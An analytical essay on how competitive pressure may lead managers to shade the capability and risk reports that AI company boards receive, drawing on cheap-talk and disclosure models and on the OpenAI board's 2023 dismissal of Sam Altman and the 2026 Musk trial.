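# Whether competitive pressure corrupts the capability and risk reports that AI company boards rely on

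## How information reaches the board of an AI company, and why it may be shaded

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a few rivals build large general-purpose AI models. Each company has at least one governance body (a board of directors, a board committee or a trust) with authority over the managers. Part of that body's job is to judge whether the managers handle the dangers of new models properly. Directors and trustees seldom test models themselves. They rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also rely on the assessments that company staff write from those tests.

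The staff who prepare reports for the board answer to the managers it oversees, and those managers have a stake in whether a model comes out sooner or looks stronger than a rival's. This competitive pressure gives managers a reason to prefer good news and their staff a reason to supply it. Shading a report means making it more favourable than the reporter's own knowledge warrants, through falsehood, omission, delay or choice of measure. A motive to shade reports does not prove that anyone does so, and a board can also be uninformed for reasons unrelated to competition.

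Different kinds of bodies oversee AI companies. OpenAI developed under a nonprofit's board, which dismissed its chief executive in 2023. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to approve releases of OpenAI's models. Since 2024, the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee has overseen safety decisions. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake in the company elects some of the directors. Meta has an ordinary corporate board. All of these bodies depend on a reporting chain, the people and documents through which a test result or warning passes before it reaches them.

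*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers should report to governments, which know far less about new models than the developers do. The list includes the results of internal and external safety evaluations, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and occasions when a company's own procedures failed or staff did not follow them. An outside director is in much the same position as a government official, and could use the same list to decide what should reach the board.

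### One result, from the test to the vote

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and its evaluation team tests whether the model can break into a simulated corporate network without human help. The company has a safety framework, a published set of rules on tests, thresholds and safeguards. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the rules require extra safeguards or a halt. The company set the threshold for this test at success in half of all attempts, and the model succeeds in 11 out of 20.

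Those 11 successes matter because crossing a threshold can delay a model's development or release. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes good practice as fixing thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each, and being ready to pause development or release if the safeguards are missing. Crossing a threshold can also lead a company to notify the government. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than its second tier of protections, and that Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk that the company had not mitigated. Both companies have since revised their policies, but a company has a clear incentive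 to prefer a result just below a threshold, because one just above it would bring expense, delay and perhaps the loss of a lead over a rival.

The evaluation team can influence a model's capability score before anyone else sees it. Its members choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the software tools the model may use, and a model with poor tools fails at things it could do with better ones. A team that stops after a half-hearted first try gets a low score without falsifying anything. Its members rarely earn a bonus for a low score, but they avoid delaying the launch and being blamed for it by colleagues, and those who hold shares benefit if the company succeeds. They also have some incentive to find high scores, since an alarming result brings a safety team attention and budget.

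The head of safety then decides what the score means. With only 20 attempts, an observed success rate of 55 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent, so she could defend "crossed", "not crossed" or "run it again". METR, which itself tests AI models, found in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that xAI and Magic emphasise quantitative benchmarks heavily, unlike most other developers. Getting from a score to a finding therefore probably involves more judgement at those other developers. Ruling "not crossed" preserves the head of safety's influence with executives, who listen more readily to someone who raises few alarms, and she may reasonably want to save that influence for a more serious case. But her name is on the finding if the model later does damage.

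Executives control the calendar and the agenda. The chief executive can order another round of tests that will finish after the launch, label the result as work in progress, or present it alongside a rival model's score of 13 out of 20. Executives also stand to gain the most from a launch, which could bring revenue, a better price in the next funding round, an increase in the value of their own shares and the prestige of shipping first.

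Someone on the executives' staff, often with a lawyer, then condenses forty pages into one. The drafter benefits from pleasing a superior and keeping the meeting short. The lawyer has a reason to leave out doubts, because a plaintiff may one day obtain the document and use them in court. By now the entry may be a literally true statement such as "Cyber: no confirmed crossing, further testing under way".

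The directors are last in the chain, and they vote. They can ask for the figure of 11 out of 20, but only if something on the page gives them a reason to or they routinely ask for raw results. They may also prefer not to know. A director who holds shares gains from the launch too, and even one who does not may dislike being the person who stopped it. Four people can each weaken a warning a little, for reasons each would defend, and together leave the board with none of it. This is difficult for any later inquiry because no one in the chain has done anything dramatic.

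### Five ways a report can fail

The board could fail to get an accurate, timely result from the network test in five ways. An executive could make a false statement to the board that the model stayed under the threshold. The board paper could omit the test, or the result could be delayed until after the vote. The drafter could choose a flattering measure, replacing the success rate on the network task with the rate over all cyber tasks, in whatever mix of easy and hard ones produces a comfortable figure. Or the team might never run the test, or run it on an early version of the model instead of the one that ships.

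Not running the test differs from the other four, in which the reporter knows something that the board does not. A reporter who never ran the test can pass on everything she knows, and an investigator who compares her files with the board paper will find that they match. To show that something went wrong, the investigator has to find the decision not to test, and people do not always write such decisions down.

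*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four kinds of practice by which a firm can impede knowledge of its risks. Firms influence what research people do and how they do it (information generation). They control who sees the results, inside and outside the firm (information visibility). They shape how others interpret and trust the evidence (perceived credibility), and they avoid or limit their own recognition of a risk (acknowledgment).

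The two lists only partly overlap. Not running the test belongs under generation, while omission and delay belong under visibility. A flattering measure falls partly under generation, if someone designs the test to produce it, and partly under credibility, if someone picks it afterwards to make weak evidence look strong. A plain false statement fits none of the four categories, and acknowledgment has no exact counterpart among the five failures. For example, a head of safety who keeps ordering new runs so that she never has to declare a threshold crossed is avoiding acknowledging a result, without lying about it or hiding it. Credibility also covers an executive who passes on a bad result but remarks that the team's methods are unreliable, which is easy to miss in a list of reporting failures.

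Ezell and Bucknall's categories are useful for studying firms and their surroundings, and the five failures are useful for comparing what one person knew with what a board received. The pair's parallels come from other industries, so they show that such practices are possible and have precedents, but not how often AI companies use them. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of proposed remedies include compulsory experiments, to address tests that nobody runs, and wider legal privileges, which make sense if fear of lawsuits stops firms from writing down their doubts.

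### Advice that the board cannot check

A report can lose most of its value without containing anything a court would call dishonest. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows more, has slightly different goals and cannot prove what she says. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because sending the message has no direct consequences for the adviser and nobody can verify it. A sentence such as "we judge the safeguards adequate" is close to cheap talk.

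In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the simplest case for an adviser who wants a higher action than the facts justify. With the bias reversed, the same model fits a manager who wants the board to think the risk is lower than it is. The true risk *t* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The manager sees *t*, but the board sees only her report, from which it forms an estimate *a*. The board's loss is (*a* − *t*)², so its best estimate is the average of the risks consistent with the report. The manager's loss is (*a* − (*t* − *b*))², so she wants the estimate to be *b* below the true risk.

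Exact reporting breaks down because, if the board believed every figure, a manager who had seen 0.60 would report 0.60 − *b*. The board would learn to add *b* back, she would subtract more, and soon the figures would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel showed that in any equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the manager reveals only the broad interval in which the risk lies.

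If *b* = 1/8, the manager wants the board's estimate to be 0.125 below the risk she has seen. With two grades, "low" for risks under 0.75 and "high" for the rest, the board estimates the midpoint of whichever range she reports, 0.375 or 0.875. At a risk of exactly 0.75 she wants an estimate of 0.625, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent between the grades. At 0.70 she wants 0.575, which is nearer to 0.375, so she reports "low". At 0.80 she wants 0.675, which is nearer to 0.875, so she reports "high". She therefore has no reason to misreport when the cut is at 0.75. If the cut were at 0.50, the board would estimate 0.25 or 0.75, and a manager who had seen a risk of 0.55 would want 0.425. That is nearer to 0.25, so she would report a high risk as "low", and the board would stop believing the grades.

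With more grades, the same condition applies at every cut: *t*ᵢ₊₁ = 2*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁ − 4*b*, so each grade is narrower than the one below it by 4*b*. At *b* = 1/20, three grades fit, with widths of about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, and a fourth would need a negative width. At *b* = 1/4, the cut between "low" and "high" reaches 1, the high grade disappears, and the board learns nothing. The last column below gives the board's root-mean-square error, which measures how far its estimate typically is from the truth.

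| Gap *b* | Most grades the board can believe | Cuts | Board's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

At *b* = 1/20, the most reassuring grade covers more than half of all possible risk levels, while the most alarming covers only the top 13 per cent. For a safety committee, this means that an alarm from a manager who would rather not raise one is believable and fairly precise, but reassurance from the same manager is vague, even when it is given as an exact figure.

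In Crawford and Sobel's model, the board knows the manager's bias, *b*, and discounts what it hears, so its estimates are right on average but less precise than honest reports would allow. Real directors may take a reassuring report at face value, in which case shading also biases their estimates. In the model, the lost information hurts the manager too. Wolitzky points out that with these losses both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium, since the manager's expected loss is the board's plus a constant, *b*². Executives therefore have a selfish reason to commit to honest reporting before the results come in, though they have a reason to regret that commitment once they see a bad result.

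Competition may widen *b*, the gap between the manager's preferences and the board's. When a rival is about to release, an executive loses more customers and more standing with investors for each week of delay, while a governance body with a duty to the public may lose little by waiting. Crawford and Sobel found that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, so a wider gap should make reports worse. But the gap need not widen if both sides feel the pressure equally. If the directors want the launch as much as the chief executive does, her reports may be candid and the company will still release the model.

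Some changes to the set-up can make reports more honest. Wolitzky considers a case where the truth can take only a few values, say 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A manager with *b* below 1/8 then reports truthfully, because the truth misses what she wants by *b* and the smallest available lie misses it by 1/4 − *b*, which is more. He also shows that a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale can credibly say which is better. By the same logic, a manager who only wants approval might be believable on whether cyber or biological risk is more serious, even where nobody should trust her on the level of either. Two advisers who both know the truth can also keep each other honest, provided the board can respond to any disagreement between them with a decision both dislike. Wolitzky warns that this condition is not necessarily realistic, but the idea behind it supports having a second source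 inside the company, such as an internal audit team that checks risk controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks.

### Evidence that the board can check

Some of what a company knows can be verified, so it is not cheap talk. For example, a director could have someone read the logs of the 20 attempts. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied an adviser who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik treats their assumption and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. Between those ends, an adviser can lie but incurs some penalty for it.

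If the manager can't forge evidence, the board can infer a bad result from her silence. Suppose she wants the board's risk estimate to be as low as possible, and the board knows she has a result. If she shows nothing, the board's first guess is the average, 0.5. A manager with a result of 0.3, or anything else under 0.5, does better by showing it. The board can then infer that a silent manager's result is between 0.5 and 1, and it raises its guess to 0.75. Now a manager with 0.6 does better by showing her result too. This repeats until only the worst result is worth hiding, so the board assumes the worst when it hears nothing. On this argument, a safety committee needs only access to checkable evidence and a readiness to treat silence as bad news.

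The argument fails when the board cannot tell whether a result exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings, and one of them depends on this doubt. Suppose the board thinks it as likely as not that the team ran the network test. Silence may come from a manager with no result, for whom the average risk is still 0.5, or from one hiding a bad result. When the board hears nothing, its best estimate of the risk is therefore about 0.59. Any manager with a result worse than that does better by keeping quiet, so about four results in ten never reach the board. If the board is 90 per cent sure that the test took place, its estimate rises to 0.76 and managers hide about a quarter of results, and if it is certain, they hide none.

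*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, which presents Dye's later model of a firm up for auction, also finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A governance body can apply this finding by setting a schedule of tests that the company must run and requiring a log of when it ran them. The company then can't hide a result by claiming that it never ran the test. Without such a log, skipped tests make hidden results harder to detect, because the governance body can't tell which tests the company ran.

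A manager can also decide what to find out. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, studied a sender who must spend resources to get information before giving advice, and proved that she passes on all of it in every equilibrium. Intuitively, she has no reason to gather detail that she intends to blur. Any damage then comes from her choice of which questions to ask, which a check on the accuracy of her reports would not detect. This result may apply only partly to AI companies, because engineers run many tests to improve the product, and outside researchers and governments run others, so managers learn things they did not choose to find out. Where that happens, Crawford and Sobel's logic applies again. But Pei's result suggests looking closely at which expensive, specialised tests of dangerous capabilities were not run, since such tests have little commercial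 use.

A false statement to directors can end a career or ruin a company's defence in court, while an omission or a flattering choice of measure is much harder to punish. If executives respond to this difference in risk, inquiries should find few outright lies and many misleading averages.

### Boards that monitor harder

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in 2007 that adding independent directors who ask harder questions can leave a board less informed. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also interfere with him more. When the board is very independent, he may decide that the advice isn't worth the interference and share less. Shareholders can then be better off with a friendlier board, because he tells it more.

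Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, tested the idea by surveying all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of publicly traded Swedish firms, of whom 628 replied. Directors who felt they often advised the chief executive also felt better informed by management, while those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion. This fits the argument, but the survey records perceptions, and some directors may see themselves as advisers because the chief executive already confides in them. Adams was surprised to find that directors on average agreed that they received sufficient information. That finding is weak evidence against shading, because directors who don't know a document exists can't tell that it was left out.

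Later theory complicates the advice that boards should be friendly. Adams and Ferreira (2009), in *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, found that a chief executive's shareholding and his private benefits from the job have opposite effects on his willingness to share information, so how much he tells the board can depend on how the company pays him. Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, added that chief executives may entrench themselves by choosing complex projects, which widen their information advantage over the board. Frontier AI models are among the hardest products for an outsider to assess, though executives have many other reasons to build them.

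Most of this literature defines success as value to shareholders. A body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists partly to resist shareholders' wishes, so a friendly relationship with management has a drawback for it that Adams and Ferreira did not set out to measure. Their warning still applies, because executives have little reason to volunteer information to a body that can stop a release but has no useful advice to offer. Such a body's formal power becomes less useful the more it relies on what executives volunteer.

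### Explanations other than competition

These models show how competitive pressure could distort the information a board receives. The strongest evidence that this happened in a given company would be reports that grew more optimistic as a rival's launch approached and returned to normal once the race was over, or messages from the time in which someone gave the rival as the reason for shading them. Evidence that managers wanted bonuses or profit is not enough, because a monopolist's managers want those too. There are also four other possible explanations for why a board did not know what it should have known.

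The directors may have been given the bad result in their papers and not read it or not understood it. Minutes and board packs can often show whether this happened, but not always, because a manager who knows that her directors skim can bury a result on page 300, which is a kind of shading.

Reports to the board may be shaded because of one executive's character. Some people habitually conceal things, even when no rival is involved. In that case, the concealment should follow the executive from job to job and stop at the company when he leaves. If competition is the cause, his successor will behave much as he did, and so will his counterparts at other companies under the same pressure.

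Honest error is hard to rule out. Eleven successes in 20 attempts leave room for disagreement about what a model can do, and new tests of new models are often bad tests. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate the risk and sometimes understate it, so a long run of errors that all favour release is suspicious, though a single one proves little. Even a long run may be innocent, because people who have spent a year racing to build a model may sincerely come to think it safer than it is. Competition would then have distorted the report without anyone shading it, and penalties for dishonesty would not help.

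The last possibility is that the directors share the executives' commercial aims. They may receive full and accurate warnings and vote for the launch anyway, or let it be known that they would rather not see the warnings. From outside, the result looks the same as a failure of reporting. The way to tell the difference is to look at what the directors did when bad news reached them in time to act. If they ignored a clear warning, better reporting probably would not have changed their decision.

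## OpenAI, 2022 to 2024: what the nonprofit board was told

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days he had a deal to return. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside, and Sutskever joined them in voting Altman out.

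Much of the evidence on what these directors knew comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Altman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath, and the lawyers questioned them about internal memos and messages. Other details come only from journalists who relied partly on unnamed sources. The main accounts are Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in The Wall Street Journal, and a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (April 2026).

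Several witnesses have interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He therefore stood to lose a great deal if his evidence damaged the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director who testified, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

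### GPT-4's features and the test in India

The directors' closest equivalent to a safety report was approval by the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman assured the directors in December 2022 that the panel had approved a set of features for the unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the two most contentious features, which let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) and deployed it as a personal assistant. In Hagey's account, the panel had approved one of three features.

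Of all the disputed items, this comes closest to a false assurance about safety given directly to the board. The evidence is thin, because both accounts depend on people who described the meeting afterwards, and neither establishes what Altman believed when he spoke. Lopatto (2026), who followed the trial live for The Verge, reported Toner's testimony that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and a chief executive could mistake a discussion in a slapdash panel for an approval. OpenAI has generally answered the safety complaints by pointing to a law firm's review, which concluded that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal.

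As McCauley left the same meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about a breach in India. Microsoft had begun a test there without a completed safety review, and Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Accounts differ on what Microsoft released. Hagey describes a test of the unreleased GPT-4, while Farrow and Marantz describe an early version of ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* refers to a deployment of GPT-4 and lists it among the reasons for Altman's dismissal. Some reports of McCauley's testimony identify the model launched in India as GPT-4 Turbo, but this probably confuses two episodes, since OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023.

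Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the Indian test on the record to Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used GPT-4. He later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the panel had not reviewed the test beforehand. It is therefore well established that Microsoft skipped the review. The remaining dispute is over whether Altman left this out of his briefing deliberately, forgot it or thought it too minor to raise.

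Toner could check Altman's claim about GPT-4's features by looking for a document that supported it. She had no such claim to question about the test in India, which shows that directors can demand evidence for every statement and still miss information that nobody gives them.

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), and she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years. She repeated her account of the launch under oath, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supported Toner's account, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according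 to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner sounded more resigned in her deposition, saying she was "used to the board not being very informed".

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, answered Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Few people inside the company expected the product to become a sensation, so this is a reasonable defence of the executives' judgment, though a weaker one of their decision to tell the board nothing. Directors who hear about a launch only afterwards have no chance to question whether it is minor.

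Competition probably affected the timing of the launch. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that executives hurried it after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, a rival's plans left less time to tell the board. But emailing six people takes only a few minutes, so haste alone does not explain why no one told them.

In 2021 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Startup Fund to invest in young AI companies, and said that it would manage the fund itself. The fund had nothing to do with model safety. In the summer of 2023, Hagey reported, a director overheard someone at a dinner party complaining that the fund's profits did not go to OpenAI's investors. Over the following months the directors learned that Altman legally owned the fund. OpenAI replied that he had set it up this way because it was quicker, that the arrangement was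 temporary, and that he took no fees or profits from it. The company moved the fund out of his name in 2024.

OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the known facts, and there is no public evidence that Altman made money from the fund. The directors objected instead that he had presented himself to them as having no financial interest in OpenAI, and that they had learned of his ownership of the fund by accident. The discovery made them reconsider the earlier omissions, which they had until then treated as separate lapses.

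### GPT-4 Turbo and the general counsel

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, as Futurism's *Under Oath* also reported. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. According to Farrow and Marantz, Kwon replied in a message that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

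Murati's testimony and Kwon's message make this the best supported of the safety episodes, but it is narrower than some accounts suggest. Altman made the statement to Murati, not to the board, which learned of it from Sutskever. Kwon's wording fits equally well whether he had caught Altman in a lie or thought Altman had misunderstood him.

Musk's lawyers went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert on nonprofit governance, said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Piedmont Exedra noted that Schizer was giving an opinion on assumed facts, and it is unclear whether the model was released without a review. Sutskever had described the episode in a memo to the directors under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion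 About the DSB". In his October 2025 deposition, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, he said that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. He also said that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he now realised he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

A false statement like this can make reports to the board inaccurate even if the directors never hear it. If Murati had believed Altman, she would have had no reason to send the model for review, and she could later have told the board, in good faith but wrongly, that everything that required approval had received it.

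### Ways around the chief executive

Nearly everything the directors learned came through channels Altman did not control, including Toner's request for documents, the employee's remark to McCauley, and the complaint overheard at dinner. Of these, a board could make only the document request routine.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on keeping advanced AI under human control, also emailed directors to say that the company had strayed from its mission and was putting products and revenue ahead of safety, according to Farrow and Marantz. He made much the same complaint in public when he resigned in May 2024. An email like his gives directors an expert's judgment that no summary from the chief executive would contain, but it doesn't give them a fact they can check the way Toner checked the approvals.

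Sutskever's memos had the greatest effect. He testified that he had discussed Altman with the three outside directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and a second memo critical of Brockman. He sent the memos only to the outside directors, in a form that would disappear after reading. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

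Sutskever, himself a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before he acted. He said he waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. He kept a serious warning from the full board because he expected some members to side with Altman. The board's composition therefore delayed bad news, a cause that the usual account of a secretive chief executive leaves out.

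The memos had serious weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. For the claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had earlier pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, Sutskever relied on Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has publicly denied that the firm fired Altman. In his memo, Sutskever suggested other people the directors could question, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but added that he had not since learned facts that changed his view. The directors got a warning by going around the chief executive, but they still needed to investigate it and seem to have done little to check it.

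In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed it with Altman and at one point supported removing her. TechCrunch reported McCauley's testimony that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to go. The episode involved a rival, since the paper praised Anthropic, but Altman allegedly misrepresented a colleague's opinion, not a fact about a model.

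Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, says he took his concerns straight to board members. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets, and that he shared it with some directors after a serious security incident. He said executives were angry that he had gone to the board, and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a planning document on safety, from which he had removed sensitive material before asking three outside researchers for comments. He also says the company told him the memo was a main reason he was dismissed rather than just warned.

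An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the personnel file. Even so, colleagues who heard his version had a reason to hesitate before writing to a director, particularly as many departing staff had signed agreements not to disparage the company.

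The spokeswoman's reply also contained evidence in management's favour. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. Cade Metz reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024) that executives told staff at a meeting that April and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and appeared to be a private individual. Management therefore did not hide all bad news from its directors. But the breach did not delay a product launch, and hundreds of employees knew of it, so executives had less reason to hide it from the board than they would have had to hide a missing safety approval.

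### Why information was not enough

By November 2023 the four directors had enough information to act on, and they fired Altman, but they told his colleagues almost nothing about their reasons. Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence, yet she testified that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

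That fear was realistic because many employees stood to make large sums from a planned sale of their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and supplier of computing power, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, signed it too.

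Microsoft's offer removed most of the board's power, because the directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop him from rebuilding the company under another owner. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed. That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

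Individual directors also came under pressure. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). By the night of 21 November, the board had agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

The directors' own mistakes contributed to this outcome. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. If the directors had interviewed Kwon and others, collected statements and explained themselves to the staff, they might have kept more support. Still, no explanation seems likely to have outweighed a share sale for several hundred people who could get the same jobs from Microsoft the following week.

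### The law firm's review

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, under a committee of Taylor and Summers. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, in *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but too hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

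The published wording supports a narrower conclusion than the one OpenAI's defenders often cite it for, that safety was not involved. Toner and McCauley also say that they acted because they had lost trust in Altman, and some of what he had allegedly misreported concerned safety approvals. A board can reasonably dismiss someone for unreliable statements about safety reviews without believing that any particular model is dangerous. The summary includes no verdict on whether Altman's assurance about GPT-4's features was accurate, or on what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo.

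Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale, which had examined whether the board received reliable information, gave its findings only orally. If that is right, directors who joined later have no written report against which to check what colleagues remember and choose to tell them. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he could not judge the investigation's integrity, though he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Two months after the review, the board set up its Safety and Security Committee.

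### What the trial added

The public first heard several of the directors' complaints under oath at the 2026 trial. McCauley told the court in a recorded deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She said the nonprofit structure could resist investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that other staff were copying Altman's dishonesty. According to Fortune (2026), Toner attributed her decision to a "pattern of behavior". Murati said Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her.

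Murati testified, however, that her criticism was "completely management related". She said she had a hard job in a complex organisation and wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She did not present herself as a safety whistleblower, which weakens any account in which the company's senior technologist tried to warn the board about dangerous models. It doesn't affect her evidence about the legal department, since someone who mainly objects to bad management can still report accurately that her boss told her something untrue about a safety review.

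Altman used part of his testimony to attack Musk's motives, saying that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers responded by confronting Altman with what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said about his honesty.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his claims, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for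 the finding. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading for appeal with its core claims untested.

### Competition or one person's conduct

Some evidence suggests that competition influenced what OpenAI chose to build and release, but in the messages and testimony made public so far, neither Altman nor anyone else gives a rival as the reason for keeping something from the directors. OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT because of Anthropic's plans, skipping a review of GPT-4 Turbo would have saved time, and Microsoft's test in India was part of its effort to challenge Google in search. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker investigation, describes a founding premise that "collapsed under commercial pressure".

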